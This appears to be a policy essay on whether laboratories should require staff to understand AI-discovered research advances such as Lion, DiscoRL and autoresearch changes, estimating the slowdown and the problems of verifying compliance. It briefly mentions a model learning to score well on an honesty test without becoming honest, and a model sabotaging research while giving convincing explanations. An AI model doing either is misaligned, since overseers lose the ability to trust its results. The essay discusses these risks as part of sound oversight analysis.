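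By 2024, theorists had found a different way to describe Lion. Suppose a weight has grown to $1/\lambda$ and its slope keeps telling it to grow further. The optimiser adds $\eta$, but the decay subtracts $\eta\lambda w = \eta$, so the weight stays where it is. Provided the weights start within this limit and the steps are reasonably small, none can ever exceed it, and Lion is in effect trying to solve

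$$\min_w f(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w_i| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \text{ for every weight}$$

where $f$ is the error. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proved that Lion converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for a solution to this problem, at the same rate as SGD. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) modelled its own proof on an earlier analysis of Lion and applied it to Muon, a newer optimiser, so the theory was useful beyond the method it was developed for.

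Chen and colleagues advise users to lower the step size and raise the decay so that $\eta\lambda$ stays about the same. The theory predicts a side effect that this advice doesn't cover. If a team divides $\eta$ by ten and raises $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1, the product stays constant, but the largest possible weight falls from 10 to 1. That could matter in a model that needs some large weights.

However, the theory doesn't explain why Lion beats AdamW. AdamW's steps are usually no longer than about $\eta$ either, so roughly the same limit applies to its weights, and converging as fast as SGD gives Lion little advantage over AdamW. People can now say what Lion does, what problem it solves and several conditions under which the gain disappears. This easily meets the description standard but only partly meets the mechanism standard.

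Without waiting for the theory, Google was already using Lion when the paper came out in February 2023, in the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click on. That seems defensible, since engineers would notice if a worse optimiser made the predictions less accurate, and they could switch back.

### Opening up a learned optimiser

A stricter test is an optimiser that is itself a neural network, because there is no short program to read. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained four of these, each on a different small problem. Each network took one weight's slope at a time as input and returned a step for that weight. On all four problems the trained network beat three standard optimisers, even though the researchers had chosen the standard optimisers' settings from 2,500 combinations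 for each problem.

To find out how, they first plotted the step against the slope, holding the network's memory fixed. The plain optimiser gives a straight line whose steepness is the step size. Known techniques change the line in recognisable ways. Clipping, which limits the effect of very large slopes, flattens its ends. Momentum, which keeps weights moving in the direction of their earlier steps, shifts the whole line up or down.

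They then looked for states in which the network's memory would stay put if the slope didn't change. Near such a state, they could approximate the complicated network by much simpler equations of the form

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g$$

which is momentum, with $\beta$ setting how long the optimiser remembers past slopes. In some of the networks, $\beta$ was exactly the value that people would have reached by tuning momentum by hand. So the network had rediscovered a technique that people had used for decades.

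The optimiser had also learned clipping and, in two of the four cases, a schedule that changed the step size over time. Like some human-made optimisers, it reduced its step size when slopes were large, but it did this in a new way, by moving its memory along an S-shaped curve of resting states with smaller step sizes at the ends.

On the fourth problem, recognising handwritten digits, the network used larger step sizes for later layers than for earlier ones. The invented optimiser with the 1.3 multiplier does the opposite, which is a reason to doubt any simple explanation of what early layers need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation. The network may have been responding to something else that varies with depth.

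They had a list of working parts but wrote that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the parts fit together. The largest model their optimisers trained had 82,250 weights, so the analysis also does not show what a network that optimises billions of weights would do. The analysis did little to bring such optimisers into use. In 2023, Chen and colleagues wrote that such optimisers, usually trained on a few small tasks, struggled with much larger models.

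Sometimes people can learn enough from a network to replace it. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a project that used reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The researchers trained a network to supply one function within an existing family of methods, then studied what it had learned and used that to write a new method as a formula. The new method performed as well as the best existing methods on a set of simulated tasks.

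A laboratory under a comprehension rule could likewise adopt the formula instead of the network, but it would have to retest the formula, because people may leave out part of what made the network work. Restricting the work to a single function, as the project did, would also help, because a single function is presumably much easier to study than a complete learning method.

### A learning rule that nobody can read

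Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind removed most of that restriction. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. In their method, DiscoRL, a separate network determines those changes. It started with random weights, so its first rules were useless. Many agents learned from it at once, each in its own environment, and the software repeatedly adjusted the network in ways that would have improved their performance. The agents also made predictions that had no preassigned meaning, and training determined how the network used them.

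The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project based on the same procedure, its training took about 34.2 billion steps of play. Oh and colleagues then trained a second version, Disco103, on a wider set of environments. They report that their rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including games not used in the discovery.

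The researchers tried to understand the result. In their analysis, the agents' unnamed predictions captured useful information about the near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent was about to become. This analysis describes what the predictions are about but explains little about how the network uses them to improve an agent.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes Disco103's machinery as an "uninspected black box" and tests it from outside. Disco103 has a memory that it carries from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, Disco103 worked well when Luo scaled all the rewards to between a thousandth and a thousand times their normal size. When Luo wiped the memory after every update, Disco103 failed with rewards below normal. This did not hold in the game Breakout, where wiping the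 memory made no difference to the range of rewards Disco103 could handle.

Another of Luo's tests shows how a score can mislead. After Luo reversed the paddle's controls in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, an older method that people designed. But the two had been learning from different amounts of stored past play. When Luo made the amounts equal, DQN did slightly better. Without that comparison, someone could have convincingly used the rule's memory to explain an advantage in adapting that it didn't have.

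People can also learn something from how the rule was made. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines why Disco103 is slow to adjust when a partner in a game changes its behaviour. While the rule was being discovered, each agent learned alone, in an environment that didn't adapt to it. The rule therefore has no way to account for how an agent's learning changes what its partner learns, and can only detect the effects later, from what happens in the game. An engineer could have guessed at this weakness from the training setup, without examining the rule's weights.

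So an unreadable advance can still meet much of the description standard, which includes knowing how the advance fails. A team that had read Luo would know to check the size of the rewards and the store of past play before using Disco103. The team would know little about failures in settings unlike those already tested, and most of Luo's tests used very simple games.

### Readable code from AlphaEvolve

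Like the Lion project, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs, but a language model proposes the edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, uses the model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, chip design and faster matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. AlphaEvolve's developers said readable code was one reason for deploying its scheduling method.

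For scheduling, that is a strong reason. Suppose the program gives priority to machines where a new job would leave processors and memory in balance. A job needs two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, and two machines each have four processors free. One has 16 gigabytes free and the other has 8. Putting the job on the second machine would leave two processors with no memory, so they would sit idle. An engineer reading this rule can see what it does and why it saves capacity, because people already understand what wastes a data centre's resources.

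The same engineer could read Lion and see what the optimiser does without seeing why it works. Both programs are short and clear, but people know more about scheduling than about optimisers. A rule that accepted readable code as an explanation would therefore work fairly well for scheduling and badly for optimisers.

People may also learn from setting up the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state and working out how to score the programs so that the search would produce valid answers. That work should help them explain which solutions the scoring favours, but someone who receives a finished program from an agent can skip it.

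### Keeping whatever lowers the score

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a project called autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes instructions in a text file. An agent then edits about 630 lines of code that train a small language model, runs the training for exactly five minutes, and checks the prediction error on text the model hasn't seen. Under the rule described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent commits the change if the error falls and undoes it if the error rises, and nobody has to explain the change.

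Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, and mentions a larger run that kept 29 of 276. One of the kept changes on the chart, for example, raises the step size for the embedding, the layer nearest the input, from 0.6 to 0.8. This increase of a third is close to the 1.3 multiplier in the invented optimiser, and the chart's label gives no reason for it.

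Another change is labelled "more cooldown helps", which only restates the result. For a third change, the agent halved the amount of text in each batch, and the reason given is "more steps". With half as much text to process at each step, the program can fit about twice as many steps into the five minutes. This explains the improvement and, unlike the score alone, suggests that the change may not suit a run that lasts for months, where the number of steps is less of a problem.

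The caption under the chart claims that "every green dot helped", meaning every change the agent kept. That is too strong if each change had only one short run. Suppose none of the changes did anything and the scores varied only by luck. The first experiment would beat the original score half the time, the second would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. In 83 experiments, an agent that kept every new best would keep

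$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{84} \approx 4$$

useless changes, and in 276 it would keep about five. Luck can't plausibly account for all 15 or all 29, but it could account for a few, and the code for a useless change is as readable as the code for a good one. The Hitchhiker's Guide calls the agent's signal "scalar and unambiguous", which is true of the number but not of what caused it.

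Others already use the results of such a loop. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports on agents that wrote programs to match rough transcripts of Quran recitation with the original text. On data held back from the agents, the best program did about ten times better than one that people had refined for months, and it has replaced that program in a working application. People adopted the agents' work because of its score on new data, though the program is ordinary software rather than a way to train models.

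Many of the changes that agents find may be easier to explain than Lion. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents improved three public training recipes by applying known techniques, without human help during the search. A team that adopts one of these changes can reuse any existing explanation of the technique, but it still has to explain why the technique helps in that recipe.

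Some developers now build part of the explanation into the search. *ATTUNE* (2026) uses an agent to speed up language model training. The agent states a hypothesis before each change, and a catalogue records how each setting works, when it helps and by roughly how much. Separate checks reject any setting that would change what the model is trained to do. *OPTScientist* (2026) searches for optimisers in a restricted language, partly because programs from an unrestricted search are hard to audit. However, a language that is too narrow can express only small variations on what people already know.

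### How long explanations took

The table sorts the cases by whether people can read the advance and whether they can explain why it works.

| Advance | Group | What people can explain | Did use come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | Readable and explained | The ideas people took from the network to write the formula | No |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling method | Readable and probably explained | What it decides, and why a good decision saves capacity | Readability was one reason for using it |
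| Lion | Readable but only partly explained | What problem it solves and where the gain shrinks | Yes |
| Most autoresearch changes | Readable but unexplained | What changed and by how much the score improved | Yes, the agent builds on them at once |
| Learned optimisers | Unreadable | Several of their mechanisms, but not how these fit together | No sign of use outside research |
| Disco103 | Unreadable | Some conditions that make it fail | Other researchers could use it before the first audit |

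Explanations that came after an advance took a year or more to appear. The proof that Lion converges on its constrained problem appeared 21 months after Lion. Learned optimisers had shown promise by 2016, four years before Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed how theirs worked, although the networks they studied were new. Luo's audit of Disco103 appeared in September 2026, the year after the rule was published, and covers only part of the rule's behaviour.

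These delays are probably longer than a determined team would need, because no one was waiting for the answers. A laboratory that couldn't start its big run without an explanation would put more people on the problem. But these cases also had advantages that most advances won't have. Each was a single method that was important enough for outsiders to study, whereas an autoresearch agent can run about a hundred experiments a night and keep ten or more changes.

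It is hard to find a case where a later explanation changed how people used the advance. The original Lion paper already advised using smaller steps, based on reading the rule and testing it, and nothing suggests that Google changed its advertising system because of the convergence proof. The explanation made the biggest practical difference in Discovered Policy Optimisation, where people used it to write the method they then recommended. This suggests that an explanation is most useful while a team is still deciding what to adopt, which gives some support for asking for one at that stage.

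### Advances that stay inside the laboratories

All of these cases are public, and they are probably easier to explain than the ones that aren't. Chen and colleagues chose Lion from several optimisers that their searches had found, partly for its simplicity. If the best program had been 60 lines long and impossible to shorten, it would have been much harder to explain in a paper.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory's agents find 100 useful changes and people can explain 30 of them. If the laboratory published 60 per cent of the changes people can explain and 10 per cent of the rest, outsiders would see 18 explained changes and seven unexplained ones. They might conclude that people can explain 72 per cent of what AI finds, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

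Commercial secrecy could have the opposite effect and hide the advances that people understand best, because a company has most to lose by publishing an advance that it understands well and that rivals could copy. Nobody outside these companies can tell which effect is larger. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads doesn't show what Claude found or whether anyone could explain it.

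According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI also publishes how often its agents succeed at research tasks and how often people have to step in. They consider the second figure the closest either company comes to reporting a measure of understanding. But it doesn't distinguish a researcher who spots a flaw in the agent's reasoning from one who notices that the program has crashed and tells the agent to try again.

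The most important missing cases concern safety. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that work on making models behave as intended. If one of them finds a training method that raises a model's honesty score, people will be able to read the code and see which answers it rewards. They will still need to know whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to score well on the test, and a score from the same test can't show which.

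## How far would the rule slow AI research, and would laboratories keep to it?

It takes people time to find out whether a training method has made a model more honest, and agents can propose hundreds of other changes in the meantime. If a laboratory has to wait until someone understands each change, its research will move only as fast as people can understand it, however fast the agents become.

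### Two days out of twenty

Suppose a research cycle, from an idea to an adopted change, takes 20 working days, and people spend two of them learning to explain the change. AI then makes the other 18 days' work ten times faster. That work now takes 1.8 days, so the whole cycle takes 3.8 days, and research goes 5.3 times as fast as before. If people spend $u$ days out of $T$ on understanding, and AI speeds up everything else by a factor of $a$, the overall gain is

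$$G = \frac{T}{u + (T-u)/a}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. However large $a$ becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed $T/u$, which is 10 here.

The table compares a laboratory that follows the rule with one that skips the two days.

| Speed-up of the other work | Cycle with the rule | Gain over the original 20 days | Cycle without the two days | Effect of the rule on the cycle |
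|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | None | 18 days | 1.1 times as long |
| 2 times | 11 days | 1.8 times | 9 days | 1.2 times as long |
| 10 times | 3.8 days | 5.3 times | 1.8 days | 2.1 times as long |
| 100 times | 2.2 days | 9.2 times | 0.2 days | 12 times as long |

The rule slows research only a little while AI is a moderate help, but it slows research a great deal once AI quickly does nearly everything except the work of getting humans to understand the advances. A laboratory could therefore adopt the rule early with little delay and find it harder to keep each year.

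The two-day figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If meeting the mechanism standard took 20 working days, the cycle would last 21.8 days even with everything else ten times faster, which is longer than before AI helped. If a good AI tutor cut the two days to one, the gain would be 7.1-fold and the ceiling would be twentyfold.

The calculation also assumes that the next cycle doesn't start until people have understood the last change. In practice the agents could keep working while people study it. With two groups of people taking turns, the laboratory could adopt a change every 1.8 days, although it would still adopt each one two days later than without the rule. Extra people help less when each change builds on the one before, as in recursive self-improvement.

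### Twenty-five auditors for a thousand advances

Checking the explanations takes time too. The proposed audit pilot would take auditors about 45 hours per case. At that rate, examining 1,000 advances a year would take 45,000 hours, or 25 auditors working 1,800 hours each. The laboratory's staff would spend about seven hours per audit, which adds the equivalent of four people.

People also have to study the advances. At two days per advance, this would take nine people working 225 days a year if one person studies each advance, or 36 if four do. That brings the total to between 38 and 65 people, which a frontier company could afford if it could find them. If each advance took one person a month to understand, this work alone would need about 89 people.

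But the number of advances could grow much faster than the staff. If Anthropic adopted one change a year for each of the 30,000 or so agents it runs at a time, auditing every change would take 750 auditors.

A laboratory could save most of this by explaining only the largest gains. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 advances each cut the computing a model needs by 1 per cent, and the other 950 each cut it by 0.02 per cent. Auditing only the 50 would take little more than one auditor. If the laboratory adopted all 1,000 anyway, its models would need half as much computing, but nobody would have had to explain 950 of the changes. If it adopted only the 50 it could explain, its models would need 40 per cent less computing than before, but about 21 per cent more than those of a rival that adopted everything.

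Research can also move faster if people have to explain fewer changes. If only one cycle in five produces something that people need to explain, the average time spent on understanding falls from 2 days per cycle to 0.4. The average cycle then takes 2.2 days instead of the original 20, a speedup of about nine times, and the maximum possible speedup rises to fifty times.

Choosing methods that are easy to explain would slow research less than it seems. Suppose one optimiser saves 4 per cent of a 100-day training run and takes two days to explain, while another saves 5 per cent and takes 40 days. The second would save one more day of training but delay the start by 38 more days, so the laboratory should use the first and study the second for a later run. The choice is much harder if the second saves 40 per cent. A comprehension rule would probably slow research only a little when it holds back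 one of the many small improvements, but a lot when it holds back a rare large one that nobody can explain.

### A company that tripled its output

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that human review would become a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed company where something like this happened. The company sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month, April 2026, when about 90 per cent of changes were labelled as written by AI.

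The number of changes had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but on a smaller share of them. For every 100 changes before the target, they commented on about 39. Later there were 310 changes for every earlier 100, and they commented on about 65. If the company had required comments on the same share as before, those 65 would have been enough for only about 167 changes, and output would have grown to about 1.7 times its earlier level instead of 3.1 times. A fixed human step slows a faster process in roughly this way, and the company avoided the slowdown by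 letting more changes through without comment.

He and colleagues found no obvious harm from this. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes after merging didn't increase. An opponent of the rule could fairly cite those results, but He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or the difficulty of maintaining the code later. The study also covers ordinary product software, where a customer may notice a fault within days, whereas a flaw in a training recipe could go unnoticed for much longer.

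The company based its target on merged changes and had no comparable measure of how well people understood them. A laboratory with a similar target and a comprehension rule would face the same pressure, and could most easily satisfy both by accepting less thorough explanations.

### What is known about Anthropic's speed

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the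 true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports researchers' tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and how well it applies to messier work is uncertain.

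Staff gave a much higher number. Those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. If AI made a share $f$ of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, progress would double when

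$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12} = 2$$

which gives $f \approx 0.55$. On this reading, almost half of what limits progress, such as waiting for experiments to finish, hasn't sped up at all. The calculation is only suggestive, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR says such reports are hard to interpret. Progress can also lag behind productivity because the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

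METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its staff changed their minds about this several times as they got more information. They heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. If people still take part in most of the work, they probably learn much about it as they go, and a description standard might add little delay today. If everything else became twice as fast, two days spent on understanding would make the hypothetical cycle about a fifth longer.

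Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the roughly 100-page report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part for anyone designing a comprehension rule, because it might have shown whether human understanding already limits the work. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

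### Is the delay a cost or the point?

People who expect AI to bring large benefits soon see the delay as the rule's main drawback. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a frontier company who thought that automating AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban on further progress would have done harm for nothing. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump also disagreed with Dario Amodei's call in September for laboratories to slow down.

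Others want the delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI, proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers worried that AI development would advance faster than people could understand or control it. A comprehension rule addresses that worry directly because it would keep research from moving faster than people could follow.

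The rule would slow each change according to how hard it is to explain, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. A well-understood method for making models much better at hacking could be approved in two days, while a harmless optimiser with a puzzling constant waited for months. The rule also wouldn't slow progress that comes from training with more chips, because a larger run with last year's methods contains no new advance to explain.

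The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four other ways for the United States to slow AI development. The group says it came up with them in less than a week and calls them tentative.

| Brake | What it would limit | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | That the company uses its computing only to serve customers |
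| Compute minimums | Research computing, by reserving about 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its computing, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Age limit | The models that may help with AI research, which must have finished training about nine months earlier | Which models do the research |
| Risk threshold | The estimated risk of each company's operations, for example to 1% a month for an existential catastrophe | The judgement of several outside assessors |
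| Comprehension rule | Advances that nobody responsible can explain | What the staff know |

The compute minimums would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with some exceptions, so that nobody could profit by disguising capabilities work as safety work. Regulators would then not have to tell the two apart, which the AI Futures Project thinks would be very hard for them.

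The group sees a drawback in limiting research to a fixed share of computing. Most of the extra time would come while AI systems were still relatively weak, but it would be worth more later, when the risks are greater and the systems could help with safety research. A comprehension rule does better, at least in the simple calculation, because its effect grows as everything else speeds up. The age limit has a similar advantage, as the AI Futures Project expects it to matter most if progress is very fast. People who doubt that progress will be that fast therefore have less reason to object.

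The age limit and the comprehension rule would also work well together. Nine months would give staff time to learn how a model behaves before they let it work on its successors, but they still wouldn't know why the next optimiser it designs works. The comprehension rule would require them to find out, though it would do little to stop a model that is already sabotaging the work and giving convincing explanations for it.

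The risk threshold is the most flexible of the five, and assessors could count staff understanding as part of a company's case that it is safe. The AI Futures Project argues that under such a threshold, companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A laboratory could therefore benefit from choosing methods that people can understand, without having to explain every change.

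### A laboratory that complies alone

If agents made most of the work ten times faster, a laboratory that followed the rule would take 3.8 days per cycle, and one that skipped the two days the rule adds would take 1.8. In 228 working days, roughly a year, the first would complete 60 cycles and the second 126. If every cycle cut the computing needed by 1 per cent, the first laboratory would end the year needing nearly twice as much computing as the second for the same result.

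The gap would be smaller if unexplained changes often went wrong, if the laboratories ran out of improvements to find, or if experiments on large models took weeks no matter what the agents did. But a company that believed the basic arithmetic would be reluctant to be the first to adopt the rule. A professor told Field and colleagues that once AI runs complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do everything they can to remove the humans.

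Recent events suggest that laboratories find it easier to endorse a slowdown than to carry one out. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. Yet during the same weeks METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled pace, and the company was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This suggests that a voluntary comprehension rule would come under pressure as soon as it became a serious burden. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because his proposal depended on others slowing down too.

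Laboratories might still keep to a modest version of the rule out of self-interest. An unexplained fault in a very large training run is expensive, so asking for a description before such a run may well save more than it costs. A laboratory has much less reason to ask for one for a small change that is easy to undo, or to insist on an explanation of the mechanism while a rival is about to release a model.

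### Explanations as trade secrets

A good explanation may be worth more to a competitor than the code. A rival with the code for the longer average that saved 4 per cent could copy the method, but a rival who also had the explanation in terms of noisy slopes would know when to use it and how to adapt it to larger batches. A laboratory that had to publish its explanations would lose much of the advantage it had gained by working them out.

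Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify its redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping others go faster is a problem for people who want to slow AI down, because openness would help outsiders check the rule but also help rivals speed up.

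One compromise is to use confidential auditors, as in METR's assessment. METR saw sensitive data and could publish its broad conclusions, disclose that redactions had occurred and say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. Comprehension auditors could work in the same way, reporting, for example, that 20 of 22 teams passed without revealing what the teams explained. A rival deciding whether to follow the same rule would therefore have to trust the auditor.

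Relying on the company's own summary would be worse. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it thought the true overall figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. A company reporting that its staff "understand" their training methods would have far more room for such wording, because there is no agreed measure of understanding.

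### Can rivals and states check?

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about red lines, which are limits on automated AI research that should trigger a large response from developers or governments if crossed. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

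Precise red lines were criticized for drifting away from the danger, and vague ones were difficult to apply. One objection was that even a compiler, which translates a program and makes it run faster, could count as a kind of AI improving software. A comprehension rule partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need to specify when AI research has become autonomous. But it has to define what counts as an explanation, and two competent examiners could disagree about that.

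The second problem was checking compliance. A researcher at a frontier company called it "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules, and some interviewees thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. A comprehension rule looks harder to check than most. An inspector can count chips or check when a model finished training, but has to question a rival's staff to find out what they understand. A government that wanted to cheat could send only its best-prepared researchers to the interview and keep back the teams that no longer understood the research.

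The United States and China would therefore probably find it easier to agree on limits to computing than on a test of understanding. In August 2026, IFP recommended that the two countries use their dialogue on AI to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. They could add a comprehension rule later, once each country's inspectors had access to the other's laboratories for simpler checks.

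The third problem was timing. One former frontier researcher said that a red line would hold back useful work if drawn too early and be useless if drawn too late. But in the earlier calculation, the rule lengthens the cycle by only 11 per cent when AI isn't speeding up any of the work, so a government wouldn't need to guess the right moment to introduce it.

Another former frontier researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A good examiner testing what people understand can recognise a bad answer that no fixed limit would catch, but everyone else has to trust the examiner.

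Five of the interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and often said so without being asked. A comprehension rule based on transparency might require laboratories to report how many AI-found changes they adopted and how many of those someone could explain, with no penalty for a low share. This would burden laboratories much less than a ban on unexplained advances and would show whether the share was falling. Field and colleagues didn't choose their interviewees at random, and 157 of the 182 people they invited didn't take part, so the split among interviewees isn't a reliable measure of opinion in the field. The interviews also took place a year before Anthropic reported that Claude led a quarter of its research.

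### Do laws or company policies require staff to understand AI's research?

As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published regime with such a requirement. The EU AI Act's duty covers people who oversee high-risk systems in use, not researchers about to train a model with a new optimiser. A company could have such a requirement in internal policies that outsiders wouldn't see.

Anthropic's published commitments cover automated research, but they are based on how much AI speeds it up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought after reading a later assessment that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic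 acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A laboratory could pass this kind of threshold regardless of how many of the changes its staff understood.

Government testing before release wouldn't fill the gap either. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A law that copied this design for comprehension audits would have the same weakness. If the agency had 25 auditors and laboratories adopted 10,000 advances a year, nine in ten would go into use without an audit after the deadline passed.

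McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its speed, where it stood against its safety policy, and new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. He didn't say whether the steps would include requiring staff to explain the changes Claude proposes.
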